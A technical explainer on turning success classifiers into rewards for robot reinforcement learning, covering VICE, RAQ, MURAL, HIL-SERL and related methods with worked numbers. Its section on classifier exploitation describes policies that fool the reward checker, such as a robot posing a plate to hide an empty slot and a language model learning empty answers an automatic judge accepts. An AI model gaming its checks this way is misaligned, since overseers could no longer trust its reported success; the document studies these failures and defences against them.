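A ranking assumes less than MaxEnt IRL does, because demonstrations don't have to be nearly optimal, only better than what the robot does. But the assumed order can be wrong. In one test environment, the untrained robot could easily do as badly as the failed demonstrations, so Brown and colleagues had to change the ranking. The order would also be wrong if the robot became better than its demonstrators, because the method would still rank their attempts above the robot's.

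With limited feedback, LEOPARD clearly outperformed the standard approach of learning from demonstrations first and then refining the reward with preferences. Combining several types of feedback was often better than using one. However, Brown and colleagues generated all the feedback by computer. The demonstrations came from policies trained on the true reward, and the simulated preferences followed the same noise model that the method assumes. The experiments therefore show that LEOPARD uses several kinds of feedback efficiently when its model of the person is right, but they don't test how well it works with the errors of real operators.

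## How a success classifier becomes a reward

Training a success classifier doesn't require a model of how people choose their actions, because the person labeling the images only judges whether each one shows the finished task. Someone who racks plates badly can still label the images correctly.

### From labelled images to a reward

The team collects images $s_n$ and gives each a label $y_n$, which is 1 if the task is done and 0 if it isn't. A neural network computes a score $f(s)$ for each image, and the sigmoid function turns the score into a probability that the task is done, $p(s) = 1/(1 + e^{-f(s)})$. Training uses the same loss as GAIL's discriminator, with labelled successes and failures in place of the demonstrations and the policy's own behaviour.

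In the simplest version, the network stays fixed after training. While the robot practises, a program passes every new camera image through the network and converts the output $p(s)$ into a reward.

Two methods are commonly used to convert the classifier's probability into a reward. One takes the logarithm of the probability, as Singh and colleagues did. The other gives 1 if the probability is above a threshold and 0 if it is below. The table shows both for a robot pushing a mug towards a coaster, with invented probabilities and a threshold of 0.85.

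| Mug's distance from the coaster | Probability of success | Log-probability | Thresholded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cm | 0.001 | −6.91 | 0 |
| 10 cm | 0.01 | −4.61 | 0 |
| 5 cm | 0.1 | −2.30 | 0 |
| 1 cm | 0.6 | −0.51 | 0 |
| On the coaster | 0.95 | −0.05 | 1 |

Moving the mug from 20 cm to 10 cm raises the probability by less than 0.01, but it raises the logarithm by 2.3. The logarithm magnifies differences between images that almost certainly show failures, so it can guide the robot long before the mug gets near the coaster. The thresholded reward gives no guidance until the robot succeeds.

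This advantage depends on the score rising smoothly as the robot gets closer, and nothing in the loss requires that. A network that jumps from near 0 to near 1 at the edge of the coaster fits the labels just as well. Singh and colleagues point out that neural networks tend to have such hard boundaries, which makes the log-probability behave much like a thresholded reward. Their remedy was mixup, which trains the classifier on blends of two images with labels blended in the same proportion:

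$$\tilde s = \lambda s_i + (1-\lambda) s_j, \qquad \tilde y = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda) y_j.$$

If $\lambda$ is 0.7, for example, a blend of 70% success image and 30% failure image gets the label 0.7. Singh and colleagues found that mixup made the reward smoother and easier to train on. But mixup doesn't guarantee that a higher reward means more progress, because blending two photographs produces two faint mugs rather than one mug halfway to the coaster.

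Using the log-probability as the reward can also encourage the robot to end attempts early. The log-probability is never positive, so if the robot can end an attempt, for instance by triggering a safety stop, it can avoid further penalties. GAIL has the opposite bias, towards long attempts. Fixing the length of attempts avoids both biases.

### Any empty slot on the shelf

Instead of training a classifier, a team could reward the robot for making its camera image match a single photograph of the goal. This works poorly when a task has several acceptable outcomes. In the bookshelf task of Singh and colleagues, the robot could put the book into any empty slot. A goal photograph shows the book in only one slot, so a book standing neatly in another would count as a failure.

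The success images for the classifier showed books in both of the available slots, and the classifier could learn what these images had in common. The trained robot usually put the book into whichever slot was nearer to where it started. (Singh and colleagues also kept retraining this classifier during practice, on the robot's own attempts and a person's answers.)

*Replacing Rewards with Examples* (Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov, 2021) tested a harder version in simulation, where an arm had to reach for an object whose size changed between attempts. The arm could never reproduce any of the example images exactly, but a method that learned from success examples still solved the task. The examples have to vary in the right ways, however. If the gripper is open in all 80 photographs of a shelved book, an open gripper may be enough to earn the reward.

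### Success at every step, or at least once

*Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) treats success as an event that either happens or doesn't at each time step. Let $e_t$ be 1 if it happens at step $t$, with probability $p(e_t = 1 \mid s_t, a_t)$, and let the reward be the logarithm of that probability. The robot never has to observe the event, only estimate how likely it is. Over a whole attempt, the rewards add up to the log-probability that the event happens at every step, given the states and actions.

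The sum of the logarithms of these probabilities is the logarithm of their product, and that product is the chance that the event happens at every step. Fu and colleagues call this the ALL query. It suits tasks such as balancing, or driving without a collision. Their ANY query suits tasks such as racking a plate, where success at one step is enough. They also define an AT query, for an event that should happen at a specified time, such as the end of the attempt.

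In each case $Q(s,a)$ is the log-probability that the rest of the attempt will satisfy the query. The ALL backup is

$$Q(s_t,a_t) = \log p(e_t = 1 \mid s_t, a_t) + \log \mathbb{E}_{s_{t+1}}\big[e^{V(s_{t+1})}\big],$$

and the ANY backup is

$$Q(s_t,a_t) = \log\Big( p(e_t = 1 \mid s_t, a_t) + p(e_t = 0 \mid s_t, a_t)\, \mathbb{E}_{s_{t+1}}\big[e^{V(s_{t+1})}\big] \Big).$$

Here $e^{V(s)}$ is the average of $e^{Q(s,a)}$ over the possible actions, so it is a probability too. The ALL backup is the backward pass of the 2008 MaxEnt method with a log-probability as the reward. The ANY backup adds the probability that the event happens now to the probability that it doesn't happen now but happens later.

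Take two attempts of three steps each. One has success probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3, and the other has 0.05, 0.05 and 0.9.

| Success probabilities | ALL | ANY |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.027 | 0.657 |
| 0.05, 0.05, 0.9 | 0.002 | 0.910 |

The ALL column multiplies the three numbers. The ANY column is computed backward from the last step. In the second attempt, the chance of success is 0.9 from the last step, $0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.9 = 0.905$ from the middle step, and $0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.905 \approx 0.910$ from the first. ALL scores the first attempt 12 times higher than the second, whereas ANY scores the second higher. Summing log-probabilities ranks attempts the same way as ALL, so a robot trained on that sum would learn to favor an attempt that looks half-finished throughout over one that looks unfinished for two steps and then almost certainly succeeds.

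The reversal depends on how long the robot can stay in the finished state. If the second attempt could continue at 0.9 and the first at 0.3, the second would also rank higher under ALL once the attempts lasted six steps or more. A plate stays in the rack once it is placed there, so ALL does little harm on that task. The choice matters more for a thrown object, which may be at the target only for a moment.

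Fu and colleagues tested such a task in simulation, with an arm that throws a block at a goal position. To study the queries alone, they set the event probability by hand to $e^{-d^2}$, where $d$ is the block's distance from the goal. Under ALL, the robot is therefore penalized by the squared distance at every step, while under ANY it gains most from one close approach. The average distance was about the same for both, 0.59 for ALL and 0.61 for ANY, but the closest approach was 0.36 for ALL and 0.25 for ANY. A random policy got no closer than 0.91. The theory predicts that ANY will get closer than ALL, but with five trials per query and a spread of about 0.2 in each result, the difference could be due to chance. A second test, with a simulated running robot, can't resolve this because the reported minimum distance under ALL (2.01) is larger than the average distance (1.33).

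Fu and colleagues found hardly any difference between the ALL and ANY queries when they learned the event probabilities from success examples and took failures from the policy's own attempts. The final distances from the goal were 0.20 for ALL and 0.23 for ANY in a maze, 0.64 and 0.62 for a walking "ant", and 0.09 and 0.11 for pushing a cylinder. In all three tasks the robot can stay at the goal once it gets there.

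The event view also connects success examples to inverse reinforcement learning. Applying MaxEnt IRL to demonstrations amounts to assuming that the event happens at every step, which is why it requires whole trajectories. ANY and AT require only examples of states in which the event happened.

Using ANY on a real robot has two problems. The first is that the formula treats each step as an independent chance of success, but a classifier's uncertainty is often about a single fact, such as whether a tilted plate counts as racked. If the classifier gives that plate a probability of 0.2 and the robot holds still for ten steps, ANY puts the chance of success at $1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 0.89$, though the real chance is still 0.2. Even a background probability of 0.05 in every image of a 100-step attempt produces an overall probability of 0.994.

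The other problem is that the backups above share the 2008 MaxEnt formula's optimism about random outcomes. Fu and colleagues therefore train neural-network policies on a different objective, the average log-probability over the robot's actual attempts plus an entropy bonus. This removes the optimism but makes the robot cautious. For example, if one policy reaches a success probability of 0.99 in half its attempts and 0.01 in the other half, while another always reaches 0.2, the first succeeds 50% of the time but has an average log-probability of −2.31, compared with −1.61 for the second. Without the entropy bonus, training would favour the second policy, even though it succeeds only 20% of the time.

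A thresholded classifier avoids the first problem if the attempt ends at the first detected success. Every probability is then 0 or 1, and Fu and colleagues show that ANY reduces to the familiar problem of reaching a goal state once. The robot gains nothing by holding still in front of an ambiguous plate unless the plate's score crosses the threshold, which alone determines what counts as success.

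### Why a good classifier can give mostly false rewards

A classifier that is right 95% of the time can still reward mostly failures when successes are rare. Suppose 2% of the images a robot sees during practice show a real success, and the classifier accepts 95% of these and 5% of the failures. Out of 10,000 images, it rewards 190 of the 200 successes and 490 of the 9,800 failures. Only 190 of the 680 rewarded images, or 28%, are real successes.

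The proportion changes as the robot improves, even if the classifier's error rates stay the same.

| Share of images that are successes | Share of rewarded images that are successes |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% |
| 2% | 28% |
| 20% | 83% |

False rewards do the most damage early in training, when there are few real successes to outweigh them. The classifier's error rates also change during training, because the policy learns to produce whatever the classifier rewards.

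Raising the threshold helps because failures are much more common than successes. If a stricter threshold accepts 80% of successes and 0.2% of failures, the classifier rewards 160 successes and about 20 failures, so 89% of the rewards are correct. Missing some successes slows learning, but the more accurate rewards are usually worth it.

If successes are rarer in practice than in the training set, fewer than 85% of the images that score right at a threshold of 0.85 will be successes. If a third of the training images show successes and the classifier's probabilities are accurate for that mixture, an image that scores 0.85 has odds of 5.7 to 1 of being a success. During practice, where 2% of images show successes, there are 49 failures for every success instead of 2, so the odds shrink by a factor of 24.5 to about 0.23 to 1, a probability of 19%. To get back to 85% for borderline images, the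 team would need a threshold of about 0.993. This calculation assumes that failures look the same in training and in practice. If the team has deliberately filled the training set with failures that are hard to recognise, ordinary failures will score lower and the threshold can be less strict.

A false positive does more harm if the attempt ends at the first detected success. In an attempt of 150 images, a false positive rate of 0.1% per image gives a 14% chance of at least one false success, if the errors are independent. In practice, neighbouring images look alike, so their errors cluster, which affects fewer attempts but makes the errors harder to filter out. Requiring several positive images in a row would remove a brief spike in the score, but it wouldn't help when an unracked plate looks racked from the camera's position.

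### Current practice

Robotics teams now often threshold the classifier's output to get a binary reward. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system that uses a separate binary classifier for each task, trained before the robot starts practicing. The robot gets a positive reward when the classifier detects that the task is complete and zero otherwise. Luo and colleagues considered graded rewards but found them slow to design, specific to one task, and sometimes infeasible.

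The robot gets its guidance from people instead. An operator first records 20 to 30 demonstrations and can take over the arm with a six-axis mouse to correct it during practice. The learning algorithm, RLPD, draws half of each training batch from the stored human data and half from the robot's own experience, so the training data includes successful attempts from the start. This makes up for the main weakness of a thresholded reward, but it requires some of the human work that success examples were supposed to save.

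HIL-SERL reached near-perfect success rates on almost all of its tasks after 1 to 2.5 hours of practice on each. The tasks included assembling a car dashboard, fitting a timing belt with two arms and whipping a single block out of a Jenga tower. Its success rate was on average twice that of imitation learning from the same amount of human data, and it worked 1.8 times as fast. These results are for the whole system, so they show that a simple classifier can be good enough, but not how much its quality mattered.

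Johannsmeier and Narang (2026) describe the same kind of classifier in more detail in *PAKT*. They start with ResNet-10, a small image network already trained on the ImageNet photo collection, and freeze its weights. They train only the layers on top, for 100 optimisation steps. The classifier takes images from cameras on the robot's wrist, shrunk to 128 by 128 pixels. Each task has its own classifier, because a seated memory module looks quite different from an inserted peg. The reward is 1 when the classifier's probability of success exceeds 0.85.

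An operator steers the robot through short runs and holds down a button whenever the task is complete. Images recorded with the button down are labeled as successes and the rest as failures. Each task gets about 1,500 successes and 3,000 failures, which would take seven or eight minutes to record at ten images per second. The operator deliberately includes near misses, such as a module pushed in halfway, seated at an angle or touching the wrong slot. Johannsmeier and Narang say these hard negatives make the reward considerably more reliable. The base-rate calculation suggests why, because with two failures for every success in the training data, a threshold of 0.85 would be far too low if the failures were ordinary ones.

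On four insertion tasks, PAKT succeeded in 98% to 100% of its test runs, compared with 85% to 100% for HIL-SERL. The improvement came from a better motor controller, not from the classifier, which both systems built with the same recipe. A new way of guiding the arm by hand also reduced the number of corrections. A frozen classifier was evidently accurate enough to train policies that almost never fail at these tasks. The tasks are favourable, however, because the rigid object is already in the gripper and the wrist cameras can see the end state. A person also watched the training and stepped in when the robot went wrong, which would stop the robot from learning to repeat many false successes.

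*WoVR+* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a success classifier to train a robot policy without running a real robot. The policy is a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions, and it practises inside a learned video model. The video model predicts what the cameras would show after each action, and the classifier judges the predicted images. This adds another source of false positives, because the video can show a success that the real action would not have produced.

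Their classifier is also a small ResNet. Its input is the views from three cameras, stacked into one picture, without actions or earlier images. In successful recordings, every image from the first annotated success onwards counts as a success. All earlier images count as failures, as do all images from failed recordings. Failures outnumber successes, so during training each class is sampled in inverse proportion to its frequency. This stops the classifier from ignoring the rarer class, but it also makes the scores too high wherever successes are rare.

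Once the classifier detects a success, the program keeps the reward regardless of what later images show and excludes the later steps from training. This rule is a thresholded form of the ANY query. It prevents the robot from collecting more reward by staying in the finished state or by repeatedly undoing and redoing the task. However, a single false detection makes the entire attempt count as a success.

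Practice in the video model raised the average success rate on six real tasks from 39.2% to 55.8%, with 20 test runs per task. Zhou and colleagues also tested a longer task, packing a phone into a box in four stages, with one classifier per stage. Success on it rose from 30% to 75%. Their comparisons help separate the effect of the reward from that of other factors.

| Training for the phone task | Success |
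|---|---|
| No practice in the video model | 30% |
| Whole task, one reward at the end | 50% |
| Whole task, one reward per stage | 55% |
| Starting at any stage, in proportion to how often the robot reached it | 20% |
| Starting at any stage, equally often | 75% |

Adding a reward for each stage gained only five points, or one run in 20, although it made the training data more informative. The algorithm compares attempts in groups that start from the same state, and it learns nothing from a group if every attempt gets the same reward. About 94% of groups were informative with stage rewards, compared with 51% with a single final reward. The last two rows use the same four classifiers but differ by 55 points, so how the training time was divided between the stages mattered more than adding stage rewards.

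### Classifying future success

All these classifiers use only the present image. If the reward is zero until the end, the learning algorithm still has to work out which earlier actions led to success. Eysenbach and colleagues combine recognizing success with finding the actions that lead to it in a method called recursive classification of examples. Its classifier $C(s,a)$ predicts from a state and an action whether the robot will be in a successful state at a later time. That time is random, with each further step $\gamma$ times as likely as the one before it. The policy chooses the actions that $C$ rates highest, without a separate reward function.

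Write $\rho = C/(1-C)$ for the classifier's odds. Eysenbach and colleagues weight the training data so that $\rho$ equals the probability of future success. It then satisfies a Bellman equation:

$$\rho(s_t,a_t) = (1-\gamma)\, p(e_t = 1 \mid s_t) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[\rho(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\big].$$

The first term acts as the reward, but $p(e_t = 1 \mid s_t)$ is unknown, so the training procedure uses the success examples in its place, giving each one the label 1 and the weight $1-\gamma$. For an ordinary step of the robot's experience, it takes the odds $\rho'$ at the next step and uses the label $\gamma\rho'/(1+\gamma\rho')$ with the weight $1+\gamma\rho'$. If $\gamma$ is 0.99 and $\rho'$ is 0.5, the label is 0.33, which corresponds to odds of 0.495, slightly below the odds at the next step. Over many updates, the effect of the success examples spreads back to the start of the task.

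This objective differs from both ALL and ANY because it adds up the probabilities of success over time. The sum is the expected time the robot spends in successful states. Without discounting, the three-step attempt that succeeds late would score 1.0, slightly more than the other attempt's 0.9.

Success examples alone don't determine how likely each state is to count as a success. By Bayes' rule,

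$$p(e = 1 \mid s) = \frac{p_U(s \mid e = 1)}{p_U(s)}\, p_U(e = 1),$$

where $p_U$ describes the person who collected the examples. The denominator, how often that person was in state $s$ at all, is unknown. Eysenbach and colleagues assume that it matches the robot's own experience, and point out that earlier methods made the same assumption without stating it.

In their example of how this can fail, a person tidies things onto a shelf at eye level, while the robot mostly works near the floor. Suppose 80% of the success examples show the high shelf and 20% the low one, while 20% of the robot's experience shows the high shelf and 80% the low one. The ratio is 4 for the high shelf and 0.25 for the low one, so the high shelf looks 16 times as successful, although both are equally good and the low one is easier for the robot. Labelling failures as well as successes, as Johannsmeier and Narang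 do, largely avoids this problem, because the person says directly whether an object on the low shelf counts as a success.

Eysenbach and colleagues also analyse a version that uses the worst case for the unknown denominator. The best policy in that case tries to reach many of the success examples instead of only the easiest ones, so it still works if some examples are mislabelled.

On all seven simulated manipulation tasks, with 200 success examples per task, recursive classification outperformed methods that first learn a reward. It learned to pick objects from a bin and to hammer in a nail, two tasks on which the other methods made no progress. In all seven tasks, the robot received the objects' positions directly. When given images instead, recursive classification solved two reaching tasks and made progress on clearing an object off a table, but it struggled with image versions of the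 harder tasks, as did every other method.

The method has two drawbacks for a team that wants a reward it can inspect or reuse. The predictions of the classifier $C$ are poorly calibrated even when the policy works well, so the team can't use them as estimates of success. $C$ also depends on the dynamics and the current policy. If the robot gets a new gripper, the team can keep the success examples but must retrain $C$.

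### Matching successful attempts

Success visitation matching keeps the ordinary success signal and adds guidance on top. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* divides the robot's past attempts into successes and failures and rewards it for doing what it did in the successful ones:

$$r(s,a) = r_{\text{out}}(s) + \lambda \, \text{clip}_\beta\left( \log \frac{w^+(s,a)}{w^-(s,a)} \right).$$

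The first term is 1 when the task succeeds and 0 otherwise. In the second, $w^+$ and $w^-$ are how often a state and action occurred in successful and in failed attempts, and the clip keeps the logarithm between $-\beta$ and $\beta$. If the robot approached a drawer handle from above in 30% of its successes and 10% of its failures, the second term adds $\lambda \ln 3 \approx 1.1\lambda$ to the reward for that approach, assuming $\beta$ is large enough. For an approach that occurred in 5% of successes and 20% of failures, it subtracts about $1.4\lambda$.

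Counting visits is impossible with camera images, so a discriminator $D$ learns to distinguish the two groups, and $\log D - \log(1-D)$ replaces the logarithm of the ratio. AIRL's reward has the same form, but its positive examples are a fixed set of demonstrations. This method adds each new success to the positive examples and continues training the discriminator.

Dense rewards often change which policy is best, but this one provably doesn't if the dynamics are deterministic and the visit frequencies are exact counts of past attempts. An action that was part of a success can lead to success again, because the same action always has the same result. An action that was never part of a success gets the lowest possible value, $-\beta$. Switching from the first kind of action to the second therefore gains nothing from the reward's second term and loses the reward of 1 from the first.

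In experiments that started from pretrained policies, the extra reward made learning much faster. On four simulated tasks, a large vision-language-action model that began with success rates of 10% to 30% reached 90% in about half as many steps as with the success signal alone. On a real WidowX arm, the success rate passed 80% on all three tasks: putting a toy corn cob in a pot, opening a drawer and covering a knife with a cloth. With only the success signal, the robot failed to improve on the first two. Learning slowed when successful attempts replaced the failed ones among the negative examples. When training instead started from scratch with 200 demonstrations, the method did no better than GAIL.

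A person judged every attempt on the WidowX arm, so the attempts were presumably labeled correctly as successes or failures. If a success classifier judged them instead, each false positive would add a failed attempt to the positive examples. The discriminator would then reward the robot for every step that led to the failure, and the robot would learn to repeat it faster than it would from the classifier's reward alone.

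## How policies exploit success classifiers, and what prevents it

A team usually measures a success classifier's error rates on images it has already collected. Those rates become unreliable once the classifier supplies the reward, because training moves the policy towards whatever scores highest, including states unlike any in the data. If some of those states are failures, the policy learns to produce failures that the classifier labels as successes, which is called classifier exploitation.

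### A pose that beats the task

Suppose a robot is learning to rack plates and currently succeeds in 40% of its attempts. The classifier scores a racked plate at 0.95 and a failed attempt near 0. The robot can also hold the plate up to the camera so that it hides the empty slot. No training image looked like this, and the classifier happens to score it at 0.9. Training therefore favours this pose, because the robot can reach it every time for an expected score of 0.9, while trying to rack the plate has an expected score of $0.4 \times 0.95 = 0.38$.

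The classifier correctly scores the real success higher than the pose. But the robot would have to rack the plate in about 95% of its attempts for trying to yield more reward than posing, and it is unlikely to reach that rate once it has stopped practising. Using the log-probability as the reward makes this worse. If a failed attempt scores 0.01, a real attempt averages −2.78 while the pose gets −0.11, and the break-even success rate rises to almost 99%. A threshold of 0.92 would rule out this pose, but not one that scores 0.96.

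Testing the classifier beforehand would probably not reveal the problem. If one in 10,000 of the images a randomly moving robot sees is a false positive of this kind, a test set of 500 images has about a 5% chance of containing one. A training run of 19,000 steps has an 85% chance of including one, and the policy can then learn to return to it.

A false positive does little damage if the policy can't reach the state that triggers it. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the same problem in language models, treats reachability as what determines whether an error is exploitable. In one experiment it covers, a model learned to give empty answers, which an automatic judge accepted, and training collapsed in 5 of 10 runs. Robots can reach many odd states, because almost any arrangement of arm, object and camera is a few movements away.

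A policy can fool people in the same way. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells a 2017 experiment in which people judged from a single camera view whether a robot hand was holding an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. More labels from the same people would not have fixed this, because the image didn't show whether the hand was holding the object, but a second camera might have.

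Singh and colleagues conclude that a policy can exploit a fixed classifier unless the classifier's failure examples cover the entire state space. Nobody can photograph every scene in which a plate is not in the rack, but the policy's own attempts show which failures the classifier currently misclassifies as successes.

### Failures supplied by the policy

Fu and colleagues used those attempts in variational inverse control with events (VICE), the learning method that goes with their event view of rewards. The user supplies states in which the task is done, and no failures. The program then repeats three steps:

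1. Run the current policy and record the states and actions.
2. Train a discriminator to separate the success examples from the recorded data, all of which counts as failure.
3. Improve the policy a little, using a reward computed from the discriminator.

In the plate example, the pose in front of the camera would enter the failure data as soon as the policy began to use it. None of the success examples look like it, so retraining would push its score from 0.9 towards 0, and the policy would get little reward for going there. The policy might then find another false positive, but the next round of retraining could lower that score too.

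VICE is closely related to MaxEnt IRL, with success states in place of whole trajectories. Write the model's distribution over successful states and actions as $p_\theta(s,a \mid e=1) = e^{f_\theta(s,a)}/Z_\theta$, where $e=1$ means that the task is done. The gradient of the examples' average log probability is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{examples}}[\nabla f_\theta(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{p_\theta}[\nabla f_\theta(s,a)].$$

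As in the 2008 method, this is what appears in the data minus what the model predicts, and the second term comes from the partition function $Z_\theta$. The program can't easily sample from $p_\theta$, so it trains the policy to do the sampling, much as guided cost learning does with its controller. Labelling the policy's states as failures therefore helps estimate the partition function as well as prevent exploitation. The correspondence is only approximate. The discriminator has AIRL's form, which accounts for the policy's choice of actions but, as Fu and colleagues acknowledge, ignores changes in which states the policy visits.

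The experiments compared VICE with a fixed classifier, trained beforehand to tell success states from the states a random policy visits. The table gives the final distance from the goal in simulation, averaged over five runs, for the ALL query. The last column is for a policy that received the true success signal, which is 1 inside the goal region and 0 elsewhere.

| Task | Success examples | Fixed classifier | VICE | True success signal |
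|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, from images | 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Ant | 500 | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Pusher, from images | 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

The ant started 3 metres from its goal, so with the fixed classifier it made almost no progress towards it. The difference in the maze is small compared with the spread between runs.

Exploitation doesn't seem to explain the whole gap between the fixed classifier and VICE. No policy can exploit the true signal (last column), but it still did worse than VICE on the ant and the pusher, so at least part of VICE's advantage must have come from better guidance towards the goal. The fixed classifier could have failed because of exploitation or poor guidance, since a final distance doesn't show whether the ant had settled in a state with a falsely high score or had no slope to follow.

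VICE also needed a lot of training. The ant and pusher tasks each took 1,000 rounds of 10,000 steps, or 10 million steps per task. At the pace of the real arm that Singh and colleagues later used, a little over one step per second, each task would take about 100 days. The image tasks used thousands of success examples because the set never grows. A network given only a few dozen can memorise them and reject every other image, including real successes in a slightly different position.

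Later versions needed fewer examples. *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) used 200 goal images per task, which took less than an hour to collect, and regularised the classifier with mixup, which means training on blends of two images. *Self-Improving Robots* (2023) used the last few states of each demonstration as its success examples, so nobody had to collect them separately.

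### When real successes count as failures

VICE mislabels more successes as the policy improves. The software suite *SERL* (2024), which offers VICE as a reward option, describes the method as adding every state the policy visits to the classifier's training set with a negative label. Once the robot starts to succeed, those states include real successes.

If all successes look alike and each training batch contains equal numbers of success examples and policy images, an optimal discriminator gives a success a score of $1/(1+q)$, where $q$ is the share of the policy's images that show a success.

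| Policy images that show a success | Score of a success, $D$ | Reward, $\log D - \log(1-D)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 3.00 |
| 40% | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.00 |

In theory a failure still scores 0, because the success examples include no failures, so the robot would still have a reason to avoid failing. In practice a network gives similar scores to similar images, and a mug 1 cm short of the coaster looks a lot like a success. As the score of real successes falls towards one half, the gap between their scores and those of near misses shrinks, and ordinary noise in the classifier's training may be enough to make near misses score higher. The policy could then drift away from a task it had already learned.

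AIRL's discriminator is supposed to avoid this by including the policy's action probabilities, but that doesn't help much when the examples are photographs. A photograph has no action attached, so Singh and colleagues sample one from the current policy. The actions are then of little use for telling which group an image belongs to, and the classifier has to rely on how often each kind of state appears.

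Keeping old experience delays the flattening. If a robot fails for 15,000 steps and then succeeds for 4,000, successes make up only 21% of its stored images, and the best score for a success is still 0.83. If the classifier learned only from recent attempts, the score would already have fallen to 0.5.

The signal can also be poor at the start of training, for the opposite reason. The robot's early attempts look nothing like the success examples, so the classifier can separate the two perfectly and score everything the robot does near 0. *Self-Improving Robots* points out that the classifier's problem is easier than the policy's, especially early on, so regularising the classifier is critical. But Li, Gupta and colleagues (2021) found in *MURAL* that common regularisers such as weight decay can create slopes in the reward that lead the robot to a dead end.

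MURAL addresses this by making the classifier uncertain about states it has rarely seen. In principle, it trains the classifier twice for each state $s$, once with $s$ added as a success and once as a failure. The first version gives $s$ a probability of success $p_1$, and the second gives it a probability of failure $p_0$. The reward is $p_1/(p_1+p_0)$. For a state far from all the data, either label is easy to fit, so the reward is about one half. For a state surrounded by known failures, the success label is hard to fit, so the reward is low. Two full training runs per state would be too slow, so MURAL trains a network in advance to adapt to one extra example in a single gradient step.

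If the classifier treats every state separately, the reward works out as

$$\frac{G(s)+1}{N(s)+G(s)+2},$$

where $G(s)$ is the number of times $s$ occurs among the success examples and $N(s)$ is the number of times the policy has visited it. A state that appears in neither gets 0.5, and a failure visited 100 times gets 0.01. The robot is therefore drawn to unfamiliar states. With a frozen classifier this would invite exploitation, but here a visit to a state that isn't a success lowers its reward.

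MURAL generally learned faster than VICE on seven simulated tasks, though Li and colleagues left tests on real robots to future work. MURAL doesn't prevent the late flattening. By the same formula, a state that occurs 10 times among the examples starts at 0.92, then falls to 0.5 after 10 visits and to 0.10 after 100. Their algorithm limits the fall by sampling equal numbers of examples and visited states. Real successes will still count as failures unless something distinguishes them from false ones.

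### Asking about the highest-scoring image

In reinforcement learning with active queries (RAQ), Singh and colleagues gave that job to a person. The classifier starts from a small labelled set, and the robot practises using the log-probability reward. At fixed intervals, the program picks one image the robot has seen since the last query, and the person labels it as a success or a failure. The program then adds the labelled image to the data and fine-tunes the classifier.

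In RAQ, the robot asks for a label on the image that the classifier scores highest. Active learning usually asks about the example on which the classifier is least certain, but Singh and colleagues tried this and got poor results. Suppose the robot has recently produced one image that scores 0.5 and another that scores 0.97. The first earns a reward of −0.69 and the second −0.03, so training pushes the policy towards the second. If that image is a failure, the label removes a false reward just as the policy begins to exploit it. If it's a success, the classifier gains a positive example, which is much harder to get than a negative one.

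RAQ mainly needs to get rid of false positives, and only high-scoring images can be false positives, so its classifier doesn't have to be accurate everywhere. But it neglects false negatives. If the robot puts a book in a slot that none of the examples showed and the classifier scores the image at 0.1, RAQ will query that image only if every other image since the last query scored even lower.

On the real robot, Singh and colleagues asked the person one question every 250 or 500 steps, so at least 99.5% of the images were never labeled. VICE-RAQ also uses the unlabeled images by combining the two methods. It treats all stored images as failures, as VICE does, and adds the images the person confirms as successes to the set of successes. Singh and colleagues also replaced VICE's original learning algorithm with soft actor-critic, which can reuse old experience, and this cut training from millions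 of steps to tens of thousands or fewer.

In the combined method, VICE-RAQ, only "yes" answers add information, because every image the person is asked about already counts as a failure. Each "yes" adds a success that the robot itself achieved, in positions and lighting it encounters but the first 80 photographs may have missed. This should also slow the flattening, since a confirmed success now appears among both the successes and the failures instead of only among the failures.

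Mixup addresses the early problem of a classifier that separates success images from images of the robot's own practice too sharply. VICE-RAQ blends the two kinds of image, and their labels, in proportions drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A network whose output changes gradually fits the blended labels better than one whose output jumps from 0 to 1. In simulation, mixup greatly improved performance at opening a door and picking up a ball, but slightly reduced it at pushing a mug.

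Those three simulated tasks used 10 success images each and five training runs per method. VICE-RAQ did best overall. On the door task it reached nearly 100% success across the runs, while the fixed classifier and the true success signal each failed in four of the five. No policy could exploit the true success signal, but, as with the ant, it gave too little information to learn from.

### Ten trials on a real arm

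Singh and colleagues also compared the methods on a physical Sawyer arm, using the mug-pushing, cloth-draping and book-shelving tasks. Each task used 80 success images, and the methods that include queries to a person also used 25 to 75 answers. Training took about 90 minutes for pushing, four hours for draping and three hours for shelving. Each success rate comes from 10 trials.

| Task | VICE-RAQ | RAQ | VICE | Fixed classifier |
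|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing | 100% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Draping | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Shelving | 100% | 0% | 60% | 0% |

Ten trials per policy are enough to distinguish an observed success rate of 100% from one of 0%, but not from one of 60%. After 10 successes in 10 trials, the 95% confidence interval for the policy's true success rate is 69% to 100%, and after 0 successes it is 0% to 31%. Two equally good policies would produce a gap as large as 100% versus 60% about 9% of the time.

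The bigger limitation is that all 10 trials test the same trained policy. Another training run might have turned out differently, and Singh and colleagues report no repeat runs on the robot. In simulation, RAQ and VICE varied widely from run to run. VICE also solved the simulated pushing task in all five runs, which is hard to reconcile with its 0% on the real one. Counting each training run as one result, VICE-RAQ succeeded in three out of three and the fixed classifier in none. If the two methods were equally good, there would be a 1 in 20 chance that all three successes went to VICE-RAQ. Together with the simulations, this is fairly good evidence that VICE-RAQ beats a fixed classifier trained in this way. It is weak evidence on whether RAQ or VICE is better, since each won one task.

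Fixed classifiers can work, since policies trained with them in HIL-SERL and PAKT almost never failed. Johannsmeier and Narang credit much of their classifier's reliability to including deliberate near misses among the failure examples, so the zeros in the table are probably due as much to the choice of failure examples as to freezing the classifier.

### Correcting the classifier during practice

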